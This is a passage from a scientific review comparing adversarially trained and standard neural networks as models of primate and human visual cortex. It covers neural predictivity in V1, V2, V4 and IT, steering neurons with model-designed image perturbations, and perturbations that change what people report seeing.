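V4 is two steps further along the ventral stream. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) used recordings from three macaques to test whether networks that recognize objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture also predict V4 neurons better. The naturalistic images were 640 grey pictures of computer-rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. The synthetic images were abstract patterns of curves and textures with no nameable objects, taken from an experiment on steering V4 neurons. Ren and Bashivan fitted each regression on the naturalistic images only, then tested it on both kinds. They kept recording sites with reliability above 0.7 and scored the models by plain correlation.

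All 38 networks did much worse on the synthetic images. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. A standard ResNet-50 predicted 85% of sites with a correlation above 0.6 on naturalistic images, but only 38% of sites on synthetic images. The network's features could still describe responses to the synthetic images, because a regression fitted on those images predicted the responses fairly well. But that regression failed almost completely on the naturalistic images. Each regression relied on a combination of features that worked for only one kind of image.

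Ren and Bashivan compared these scores with six measures of recognition accuracy: on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, photographs selected because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, photographs with added noise or blur, and images under adversarial attack. Only accuracy under attack correlated significantly with neural predictivity, and only on the naturalistic images. Most of that correlation came from weak attacks, which fits the V1 results.

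Across the 38 networks, robust accuracy didn't track predictivity on the synthetic images, yet the five networks that best predicted V4 on those images had all been adversarially trained. The likely explanation is that predictivity peaks at moderate robustness. When Ren and Bashivan compared ResNet-50s trained at different L2 budgets, predictivity rose with the budget and then fell. The most robust networks were past the peak, so ranking all the networks by robustness would hide the advantage of moderate adversarial training. On naturalistic images, a ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 0.25 predicted nearly every site slightly better than the standard network did. On synthetic images, the gains varied more across sites and were large at some.

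Deeper and wider networks also generally predicted V4 better. Momentum Contrast, which trains a network without labels by teaching it to match different views of the same picture, substantially improved predictions for the synthetic images. So a better score on unfamiliar pictures doesn't necessarily mean that a network is more robust.

### Where the advantage fades

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared how well robust and standard networks predict responses in four visual areas. The V1 and V2 data were responses to 135 texture images, and the V4 and IT data were responses to 3,200 pictures of objects. The early layers of a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 3 predicted V1 with less error than those of a standard ResNet-50. The two networks' errors differed little in V2, V4 and IT. A network trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255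 gave similar results.

For V4, this seems to contradict Ren and Bashivan, who found improvements at nearly every site. The difference in budgets may explain the discrepancy, since Canatar and colleagues used a budget of 3, twelve times that of the network in Ren and Bashivan's site-by-site comparison. If the inverted U holds for both datasets, most of the advantage would already have disappeared at that budget.

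Their theory also helps to explain the gain in V1. It splits the prediction error of a ridge regression into a sum over the principal components of the network's responses:

$$E(p)=\sum_i W_i\,E_i(p),\qquad E_i(p)=\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

*W<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the neurons' response variance that lies along component *i*, and λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the variance of that component in the network. The number of training images is *p*, and κ and γ depend on *p*, the penalty and all the λs. The regression learns high-variance components first, because *E<sub>i</sub>* shrinks quickly when λ<sub>*i*</sub> is large. A network therefore predicts the neurons' responses well from limited data if those responses vary mainly along the network's high-variance components.

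Adversarial training could change the variances λ, the alignment *W*, or both. To separate these effects, Canatar and colleagues computed the error for every pairing, for example the standard network's variances with the robust network's alignment. The robust alignment gave lower V1 error whichever variances they used. In the early layers, where robust networks have their advantage, the choice of variances hardly affected the error. Because the power-law exponent is calculated from the variances alone, this result would explain why Kong and colleagues found it such a poor guide. Adversarial training seems to improve V1 prediction more by changing which patterns dominate the network's activity than by changing how fast the variance falls off.

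The texture dataset is small, and the theory matched the measured errors less closely in V1 and V2 than in V4 and IT. Still, a study of individual V2 neurons also suggests that early vision is where adversarial training helps. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, used recordings of 103 V2 neurons responding to textures and to noise with the same spatial frequencies, and sorted the neurons by how well a hand-built V1 model predicted their responses (the best predicted being the most V1-like). An AlexNet adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 predicted V2 responses better overall than the standard AlexNet, but mainly because it did better on the V1-like neurons.

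One group of researchers wanted a better model of V2 that didn't need adversarial training. They thought that ordinary training constrains only a network's final answer, so the early layers can learn features that no brain would use. They trained the first two layers of an AlexNet separately, without labels. Each layer receives two slightly different versions of a patch of a photograph and learns to respond to both in the same way, while keeping its output features as unrelated to each other as possible. The first layer gets patches 48 pixels wide with small shifts and changes of scale. The second gets patches twice as wide with larger changes, because it can handle more complicated patterns. Predictions of V2 got worse when the researchers didn't match the difficulty of the task to the capacity of the layer.

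The resulting model, LCL-V2, explained more of the variance in V2 responses than the adversarially trained AlexNet did. Both models predicted V1-like neurons well, but LCL-V2 was about five percentage points better on the neurons least like V1. V2 neurons, unlike V1 neurons, respond more strongly to textures than to matched noise, and LCL-V2 also reproduced this effect better. The ranking of 15 texture families by the size of the effect correlated at 0.90 between LCL-V2 and real neurons, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 0.58 for the standard one.

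Parthasarathy and colleagues then froze the two layers and trained the rest of an AlexNet on top of them to recognize objects. This network kept its recognition accuracy, whereas adversarial training at the same budget had lowered AlexNet's by about 17 points in Chen and colleagues' measurements. On distorted and stylized pictures, the network was more accurate than the other AlexNets, and its errors were more like people's. Error consistency measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The network's error consistency with people was 0.211, compared with 0.176 for the adversarially trained AlexNet, 0.165 for the standard one, and 0.43 between people. This is good evidence that adversarial training isn't necessary for a better fit to early vision. However, the comparison only involves AlexNets, and the researchers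 haven't yet extended the method past the second layer.

The public platform *Brain-Score* compares submitted networks with recordings from several visual areas and also runs behavioural tests. Among its entries, Parthasarathy and colleagues found no positive relationship between ImageNet accuracy and fit to V1 or V2. The deep networks that fit these two areas best were mostly ones trained to resist adversarial attacks. By June 2024, LCL-V2 had overtaken these robust networks on V2, with the highest score of any architecture on the platform. For IT, more accurate networks tended to fit somewhat better, though not among those above 70% accuracy, so robust networks have no similar lead there.

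Robust networks aren't the best available models even of V1, the area they predict best. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests, hand-built filters based on V1 research explained more variance than any fully trained network, including the robust ones. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a conference talk titled *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*.

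### Decisions read out from neurons

A regression can use whichever of the network's features best predict each neuron, so a good score doesn't show that the network and the brain would use the same information to recognize an object. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) introduces a measure that doesn't fit features to each neuron.

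For two categories, such as cars and chairs, the researchers find the weighted sum of the monkey's neural responses that best separates pictures of one from pictures of the other. Each picture's value on this sum is its *decision variable*, which is high for an obvious car, low for an obvious chair and in between for an ambiguous picture. They do the same for the network, using the layer just before its final answer, and then correlate the two sets of values within each category. A high correlation among the cars means that those with the most chair-like values for the monkey tend to have the most chair-like values for the network too. The researchers repeat this for every pair among eight categories and average the results, and no step fits the network to the monkey's neural responses.

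Noise would lower the correlation, so they split the neurons, or the network's units, into two halves and compute a decision variable from each. For observers *A* and *B* the corrected value is

$$\rho=\frac{\left(r_{A_1B_1}\,r_{A_1B_2}\,r_{A_2B_1}\,r_{A_2B_2}\right)^{1/4}}{\left(r_{A_1A_2}\,r_{B_1B_2}\right)^{1/2}}$$

If every correlation between the observers is 0.2 and each observer's halves correlate at 0.7, the result is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29.

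The data came from two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each animal.

| Comparison | Mean decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| Monkey with monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Robust networks were no more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were. The gap of 0.02 is well within the spread of the standard networks, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training reduces similarity to the monkeys. More surprisingly, robust networks of different architectures agreed with each other more than the two monkeys did (last row). Adversarial training therefore seems to push networks toward a common way of separating the categories, one that the monkeys don't share. Among the standard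 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation of −0.70).

The sample was small, with two monkeys and 200 neurons, and the animals viewed the pictures without a task that required them to tell cars from chairs. The choice of robust networks may also matter. Qian and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, where the usual ImageNet budget permits perturbations with an L2 norm more than ten times the budget of 0.5 at which V1 predictivity levelled off. Networks with light adversarial training might do better, but nobody has yet published this measure for them.

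### Why scores on natural images bunch together

Many networks get almost the same score, even when their design and training differ greatly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tested a broad range of vision models on brain scans of people watching natural videos and found comparable scores throughout. Many of the models were effectively equivalent relative to the variation between viewers. A standard and a robust network could tie on such a test for two quite different reasons.

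One is that the two networks make the same predictions. Features that are distinct in principle often go together in natural images, as fur and an animal's outline do, so a regression can use either and arrive at nearly the same forecast. Suppose the predictions of two models correlate with each other at *c*. Rescale both sets of predictions and the recordings to have mean zero and length one, and call them *a*, *b* and *y*. The difference between the models' scores is (*a* − *b*)·*y*, which can't exceed the length of *a* − *b*:

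$$|r_a-r_b|\;\le\;\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

With *c* = 0.98, the scores can't differ by more than 0.2 for any set of neural responses, and the difference will usually be much smaller. Recording from more neurons doesn't help, so the experimenter needs images for which the models make different predictions.

The other cause is that the networks make different errors that add up to the same total. For example, a model with four error components of 0.1 each and a model with forty of 0.01 each both have a total error of 0.4. Canatar and colleagues found that in V2, V4 and IT, robust networks had about the same total error as standard ones but concentrated it in fewer components. Ren and Bashivan found that models with nearly equal scores on a V4 site could differ widely in their predictions for individual images. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved the score, which could not happen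 if they all made the same errors.

One response is to compare models on something other than accuracy. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* built encoding models of high-level visual areas from a large set of human brain scans. All predicted responses to new photographs with correlations above 0.46. All were also highly sensitive to attacks, and image changes too small to see (at most 3/255) often altered the predicted response dramatically. The models varied about twelve times more in this sensitivity than in their accuracy (a normalized variance of 0.025 against 0.002). Sensitivity therefore distinguishes the models better than accuracy does, but by itself it doesn't show which is closest to the brain. A similar study, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, found that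 adversarially training the encoding models made them more robust but less accurate at predicting brain responses.

A more direct approach is to design stimuli for which the models make different predictions, and the clearest demonstration comes from hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard and a robust version of a network that recognizes spoken words in background noise. On natural sounds, the two predicted fMRI responses in human auditory cortex almost equally well, and their predictions were nearly as similar as those of one model trained on two separate sets of sounds. The researchers then synthesized new sounds, adjusting them until the two models' predictions were uncorrelated across the auditory cortex while each model still predicted large differences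 between sounds. They played these and some natural sounds to six new participants. The robust model predicted responses to the synthetic sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell close to zero in nearly every voxel. The test may disadvantage the standard model, because its predictions are easier to manipulate and the synthesis could have separated the two models mostly by making the standard one's predictions wrong. That is still a real failure, since the standard model predicted large responses that the brain didn't produce. The experiment covers one pair of networks and six listeners, so it doesn't settle how much better than standard models robust vision models would predict responses to images designed in the same way.

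## Steering neurons with images designed from robust models

An encoding model predicts how a neuron will respond to an image, so experimenters can also use it to design images. They choose a target response, change an image until the model predicts that response, show the image to the animal, and compare the recorded response with the prediction. Skrill and colleagues did something similar with sounds, and the results for vision are consistent with theirs.

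The design step uses more of the network than ordinary prediction does. Write the encoding model as $\hat r(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where φ(*x*) is the list of activations in one layer and *w* holds the regression weights. The direction in pixel space that raises the predicted response fastest is

$$\nabla_x \hat r = J(x)^{\top} w,$$

where *J*(*x*) records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes. Two networks can make the same predictions for ordinary photographs and still have quite different gradients, so they will produce different images when an experimenter tries to excite the same neuron. The experiment goes back to Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), who used a standard network in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* to make images that activated chosen V4 sites unusually strongly.

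### How sensitive IT neurons are

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this approach to attack IT cortex in a macaque. They recorded from 21 *sites*. A site is the tissue around one electrode, and its signal usually combines the activity of several nearby neurons. Earlier studies of IT had changed images far more, because researchers expected IT neurons to ignore smaller changes.

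Nobody can compute the true gradient of a monkey's neuron, so Guo and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 as a stand-in and improved it over six days:

1. Attach a regression with random weights to the network, with one output per site.
2. For each site and photograph, run PGD on the model twice, once to raise the response and once to lower it, and keep the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
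3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images in shuffled order, for a tenth of a second each, and count the spikes.
4. Retrain the model on the day's recordings.
5. Return to step 2 the next day with new photographs.

At an L2 budget of 1, the attacks on the last day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as the attacks on the second day did. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, which helps explain why earlier work missed this sensitivity.

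To compare spikes per second with a network's arbitrary units, they divided each site's or unit's largest response change by its normal variation:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the response of site *i*, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means a perturbation changes the response by as much as the site's responses typically vary between photographs. Noisy recordings would inflate this number, because two noisy responses differ even when the perturbation has no effect. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. On average, this can underestimate a site's sensitivity but not overestimate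 it.

Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 changed the activity of units in the last layer before its output by more than ten times their normal variation on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But two robust networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider variant, both trained at a budget of 3, had units that were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is also a lower bound, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts.

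Small perturbations could reverse a site's preferences. For 17 sites, the researchers found the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses. A perturbation with an average L2 size of 4.0 was enough to raise the response to a least-preferred image to the level of a preferred one. At a size of 10, about a thirteenth of the typical distance between two photographs, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered images usually didn't look like members of those categories.

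This weakens the common belief that brains are far more robust than any artificial network. People's recognition seems stable, and researchers had assumed that the neurons behind it were stable too. Guo and colleagues also showed 50 people online pairs of images and asked whether they were identical. At a perturbation budget of 1, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but perturbations of that size still changed the responses of the monkey's IT sites.

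Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, since nobody had attacked it in the same iterative way. Alternatively, the neural population or a later brain area may correct the errors of individual neurons. Averaging could do this if the neurons agree about the object but are vulnerable to different perturbations. If 100 neurons carry the same information and their gradients are equally long but perpendicular, the best attack on their average moves it only a tenth (1/√100) as far as an equally large attack on one neuron moves that neuron. Each attack in the experiment targeted a single site, so the results can't show whether the brain has such protection. They also come from one monkey, and they support a claim about individual sites under small L2 perturbations, not about the robustness of vision in general.

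Guo and colleagues chose their starting network by comparing ResNet-50s trained at different budgets. They measured how closely each layer's overall responses resembled those of IT, how well the layer predicted IT, and how well perturbations designed to change the layer's responses also changed those of IT neurons, without any regression between the two. The same layer of a network trained at a budget of 2 scored best on all three measures. The perturbation test separated the candidates most clearly. If that holds more generally, steering should reveal differences between models that prediction does not.

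### Moving a response by set steps

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested this directly with a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They recorded from two macaques' face patches, which are small regions of IT that respond strongly to faces. They used each network to fit an encoding model to the responses to 800 photographs. For many recording sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. They then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

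For each site and each model, the researchers started from ten *seed* photographs and made 11 versions of each, with target responses evenly spaced from below the seed's response to above it. They made these versions with *feature accentuation*, which follows the encoding model's gradient to strengthen or weaken the features the model relies on. The same monkey saw the images the next day. This test is called *parametric control*, and its score is the correlation between the target and recorded responses, averaged over seeds.

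| Monkey | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 (± 0.055) | 0.470 (± 0.116) |
| Second | 0.711 (± 0.123) | 0.308 (± 0.189) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the five sites. A correlation of 0.855 means the intended level accounts for about 73% of the variance in the responses, compared with 22% for a correlation of 0.470. The score only measures whether the response rises steadily with the intended level, so a model whose images consistently produced half the predicted change could still score 1.

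The size of the image changes is a possible confound. A robust model usually needs a larger change to the image for the same predicted effect, and larger changes might change a neuron's firing more, whatever they depict. Prince and colleagues also tested both models on the same images, made so that one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. A difference in size could not favour either model in this test. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

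In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report that the robust model's images had stronger object contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard model mostly changed textures such as fur. This is the researchers' own description, but it is a plausible reason for the difference in control at sites that respond to faces.

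That experiment was small, with five sites per monkey and one pair of networks. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, described a larger one with five macaques and ten networks, covering V4, anterior IT and V3, an area next to V2. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. All except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images they produced differed substantially. The robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently gave graded control, with correlations above 0.8 for some recording channels. The advantage of robust models therefore isn't limited to ResNet-50 or to face patches. In August 2026, Prince and others followed with a preprint, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*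 cites this preprint as evidence that robust models control neurons better than non-robust ones.

That paper also warns against overinterpreting such results, because an image can have the intended effect even if the model only partly matches the brain. Parametric control requires the model to be right about one direction of change from each seed photograph, and such a model could still divide pictures into categories differently from the monkey.

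### Why good prediction doesn't guarantee control

Two models can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in their ability to control it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this with a simplified linear model. Prediction depends on *w*·*x*, the sum of a natural image's features *x* weighted by *w*. Control means changing the image in the direction of *w* itself. If natural images hardly vary in some direction, an error in the weight for that direction has almost no effect on the predictions, but it shifts the designed images in the wrong direction.

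Two features are enough to see the effect. Suppose that the first measures broad shape and has a variance of 1 across natural images, and that the second measures fine texture and has a variance of only 0.01. The two are uncorrelated. The neuron responds only to shape, so its true weights are *w*\* = (1, 0). A regression recovers the shape weight correctly but gives texture a weight of *b*. Its predictions for natural images then correlate with the neuron's noise-free responses at

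$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.01\,b^2}}.$$

To raise the predicted response by *t*, the most efficient image change is *t**w*/‖*w*‖². The neuron's response actually changes by

$$t\,\frac{w\cdot w^*}{\|w\|^2}=\frac{t}{1+b^2}.$$

The first formula multiplies the texture error by 0.01, and the second does not scale it. The last column of the table below is the correlation expected from a sweep of 11 evenly spaced levels, from −2 to +2, if the recorded responses have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

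| Fitted weights (shape, texture) | Correlation on natural images | Actual change when the model predicts +2 | Correlation across the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| (1, 1) | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| (1, 3) | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

The model with weights (1, 3) predicts the neuron's responses to natural images nearly as well as the correct model does, but the image designed from it produces only a tenth of the predicted change. That image shifts texture by 0.6, six times the normal standard deviation, and barely changes shape. The neuron's response is therefore small and mostly obscured by noise.

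Such errors are easy to make. In ordinary least squares, the uncertainty in a weight is proportional to 1/√(*n*λ), where *n* is the number of images and λ is the variance of that feature. The texture weight is therefore ten times as uncertain as the shape weight. With 100 images and response noise of 1, the typical errors are 0.1 for shape and 1 for texture. Ridge regression limits these errors, but it penalizes weights on the network's features and does not account for how strongly those features depend on fine pixel detail. Wang and colleagues also use random matrix theory to predict which weights will have the largest errors for a given number of images, number of features and level of neural noise.

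The account fits puzzling observations that Wang and colleagues take from Prince's experiments. Models that fail at control tend to produce changes at high spatial frequencies, where natural images have little variance. Some of these models can still predict which images made with other models will work. In the example, an image from the correct model changes shape by 2 and leaves texture unchanged, and the model with weights (1, 3) correctly predicts a change of 2. It is wrong only for images that change texture. For an image that raises shape by 1 and lowers texture by 1, the correct model predicts a rise of 1 and the model with weights (1, 3) predicts a fall of 2, while the neuron's response rises by 1. Prince and colleagues' images with opposite predictions may have worked the same way.

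The theory concerns regression in general, so its connection to adversarial training is an inference. Srinivas and colleagues found that moderately robust networks become less sensitive to changes off the manifold of natural images while keeping most of their sensitivity along it. In such a network, a regression error is less likely to produce a gradient toward unnatural images. Part of the robust models' advantage may therefore come from keeping image changes natural, rather than from features that better match what IT neurons respond to. If so, a standard model should catch up when experimenters restrict its images to natural changes. Wang and colleagues propose on-manifold feature accentuation to improve control, and comparing standard and robust models under that restriction would test this explanation.

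Restricting a model's images to the natural image manifold probably won't remove the whole difference. A model that alters fur to drive a neural site that responds to facial contours changes the wrong feature, and because fur is a natural texture, the restriction would not correct that mistake.

### Fragile models of human visual areas

The regression account implies that each standard encoding model should have its own arbitrary sensitive directions. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard …*, found this in models of the human brain. They used four people's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, in brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. They built encoding models from 14 pretrained networks and from ResNet-50s trained adversarially with different perturbation budgets, then adversarially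 perturbed images to change the predicted responses.

Perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment suggested people couldn't see, could push the predictions of standard models far outside the normal range. In one example, a photograph of a face should have strongly activated the face area, but a barely visible perturbation moved the prediction to the opposite extreme. Shuffling the same perturbation across the image removed almost all of its effect. The robust models' predictions were much more stable.

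McNeal and Ratan Murty treat this fragility as a clear departure from the brain, because an invisible change shouldn't alter a brain response. Guo and colleagues' results make that reasoning less certain, since IT sites in the monkey did respond to changes that people couldn't detect. The comparison therefore depends on both how far a response moves and the direction of the image change that moves it.

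The standard models were sensitive to different directions of image change. A perturbation that strongly affected the model it came from usually had little effect on the others. McNeal and Ratan Murty also calculated which image changes would most alter the predicted pattern of responses across the 50 best voxels in each area. The most effective directions for different models were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions would be too, so the models' sensitive directions overlapped little more than expected by chance. Robust models shared more of their sensitive directions, and perturbations made with them transferred better to other models.

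Robust models also produced interpretable images when the researchers allowed larger perturbations. Images became more face-like when designed to raise the predicted response of the face area, and less face-like when designed to lower it. For the place area, raising the predicted response turned people into parts of the background. Changes with standard models stayed too small to see because a tiny perturbation was enough to produce the target prediction.

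These results are a reason to test robust models in people, but they don't yet show that the robust directions are "brain-like". McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't show the designed images to anyone in a scanner, and they say their predictions need to be tested that way. The robust networks all had the ResNet-50 architecture and the same kind of training, which could account for much of their agreement. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks can agree closely with each other on decisions that monkeys don't share.

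In McNeal and Ratan Murty's earlier work, adversarial training had somewhat reduced accuracy in predicting brain responses. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* also reports that a *sparse* mapping, a regression that predicts each voxel from only a few features, improved robustness by up to 51% while preserving accuracy. The regression account would suggest this result, since many small weights can matter little for prediction and still add up to a misleading gradient. Because changing the regression improved robustness, the fragility doesn't come from the network alone.

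### Steering several neurons at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise one site's response without changing its neighbours' responses, which is harder than just raising it. They tested three macaques, using a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 2. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted an encoding model to a population of about ten IT sites. Overnight they designed perturbations for new photographs, and the next day they showed the perturbed photographs to the monkey.

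They described each goal as a direction *û* in the space of the sites' responses. For one site, the direction has a 1 for that site and a 0 for the rest, and for several sites at once it has equal positive values for each. If Δ is the change in the population's response, the intended effect and the side effect are

$$\text{DM}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \text{DOM}=\frac{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

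where *n* is the number of sites. DM stands for direction modulation and DOM for direction orthogonal modulation. When the goal is a single site, DM is the change at that site and DOM is the root-mean-square change at the others. So if the target rises by 3 units and every other site changes by 1, the ratio is 3 to 1. The unit, σ, is the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, and about 4σ covers its normal range from lowest to highest.

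In one experiment with seven sites and 50 photographs, perturbations aimed at three of the sites raised responses there by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average. The most responsive of these sites fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and at 514 for the perturbed ones. Responses at the other sites typically changed little.

Across four experiments with more general directions, the typical intended effect was 2.7σ, which was 2.6 times the side effect for individual images. When the researchers averaged the responses over many images first, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs and partly cancelled. In three of these experiments, they had chosen the eight directions that the model predicted would be easiest and the two it predicted would be hardest, so the average probably overstates how well the method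 works in general. Lowering responses worked less well than raising them.

Each photograph needed its own perturbation. When Gaziv and colleagues used the model to search for a single perturbation that would work on any image, the predicted effect averaged about zero. The method worked on rapid sequences that imitated natural eye movements by showing eight crops of a scene for about 180 milliseconds each. The effect there was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ in the usual laboratory presentation.

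The model generally predicted which directions would be easier to achieve, but it overestimated how strong and precise the effects would be. The network's features may differ from the monkey's, or the features may be adequate but the regression may get their weights wrong. Gaziv and colleagues examined the second possibility in a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the same network, so that the features were correct by construction and only the regression could introduce errors. Even with as many fitting images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times smaller than predicted. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that small errors in the weights can ruin control, and it shows that using a robust network doesn't fully protect against them.

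Gaziv and colleagues used only a robust model, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the control depends on adversarial training. Prince and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point, although they measured control of one site at a time.

The researchers describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible and suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. They base this on looking at the images. They did not measure whether the perturbations changed what the monkeys or human viewers reported seeing, and they leave that to future work.

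## Changing what people see with small perturbations

Before Gaziv and colleagues steered neurons in monkeys, two of them had used the same method on people, who can report what they see.

These experiments test whether a perturbation *transfers* from a network to people. Researchers alter an image so that a network switches to another category, then show the altered image to people. If people switch too, they and the network are both sensitive to that perturbation in that image. If only the network switches, it relies on a feature that people don't use, or that affects them too little to change their answer. For example, GoogLeNet labels a slightly altered image of a panda as a gibbon, but people still see a panda.

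### Moving people between nine categories

In their 2023 study, Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then had unlimited time to choose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

The perturbations came from four ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In *disruption* mode, the perturbation raises the network's loss for the correct label, which pushes the image out of its category without specifying a new one. In *targeted* mode, it lowers the loss for a chosen label, and the researchers made a separate image for each of the eight wrong categories. Perturbation sizes ranged from 0.1 to 50, but the study concentrates on those up to 30, where random noise hardly affects recognition.

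Some participants occasionally press a button without paying attention. The researchers estimated how often from easy trials with a blue circle or triangle, and corrected each person's scores:

$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/N}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of choosing a category, γ is the share of random answers and *N* is the number of options. At the average γ of 4.9%, the correction would raise an observed rate of 57.6% only to 60%. The table gives corrected results at a budget of 30. The figures for random noise come from the supplement to the conference version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

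| Change to the image | People's reports |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% wrong |
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong |
| Disruption, robust network (trained at 3) | about 90% no longer name the original category |
| Targeted, robust network (trained at 3) | 60% name the chosen category |
| Targeted, standard network | no targeted effect |
| Blending with a photograph from the chosen category | no rise above baseline |

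The baseline rate for picking the target category is lower than the 11% expected from random guessing among nine options. It would be about 1.5% if the errors on unaltered images were spread evenly over the eight wrong labels. Image changes made with the standard network to disrupt recognition had only a very weak effect on people.

Targeted perturbations began to work at budgets well below 30. Gaziv and colleagues report that people chose the target more than 10% of the time once the budget reached about 9 for perturbations from the network trained at 3, and 11 for those from the network trained at 10. With perturbations from the standard network, people never chose the target that often. Some of the thresholds they report for other methods fall outside the range of budgets they say they searched, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

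The network trained at a budget of 3 was the most effective overall. Training at 1 produced weaker effects on people, and training at 10 produced less disruption for a perturbation of the same size. V1 prediction had already levelled off at a training budget of 0.5, so the best amount of adversarial training seems to depend on the test. Networks trained with an L∞ budget were much less effective at shifting people's perception toward a target.

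To compare people with networks fairly, the researchers tested a *surrogate*, a network with the same design and training as the one used to design the images but different random starting weights. They didn't test the original network because the attack had exact access to its gradients. For the same amount of disruption, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the robust surrogate did. The standard surrogate was very sensitive to the standard network's perturbations, which people barely noticed. Adversarial training therefore removed most of the gap between people and networks, but not all of it.

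The remaining factor of two contrasts with the monkey recordings, in which single IT sites were slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. Brain areas after IT may correct some of the disturbance. The attack on people may also be too weak, because it relies on a network's gradients, which only approximate those of human vision. A better model might yield smaller perturbations that still change what people see.

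### Other starting images and targets

The targeted perturbations also worked on images from outside ImageNet. At a budget of 30, people chose the target for 51% of images of the same nine categories from another source, and for 55% of arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. The researchers also moved images toward categories outside the original nine, such as koala, octopus and zebra. They averaged the network's representations of 60 photographs of each animal, then adjusted the starting image so that its representation approached that average. These perturbations still moved people's choices toward the intended animal, though less often on average.

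Some images combined two categories, such as frog and bird, and people often split between the two answers. Combining three categories within the same perturbation budget was much harder.

When the starting image was pure random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, the highest rate of all. But the resulting images for some categories often weren't convincing. Participants had to choose one of nine labels, and a vague shape in static may resemble a crab more than it resembles the other eight. The 70% therefore overstates how often people would have named the animal unprompted. Agreement on this forced choice also doesn't mean that people and the network would generally agree about images very unlike natural photographs.

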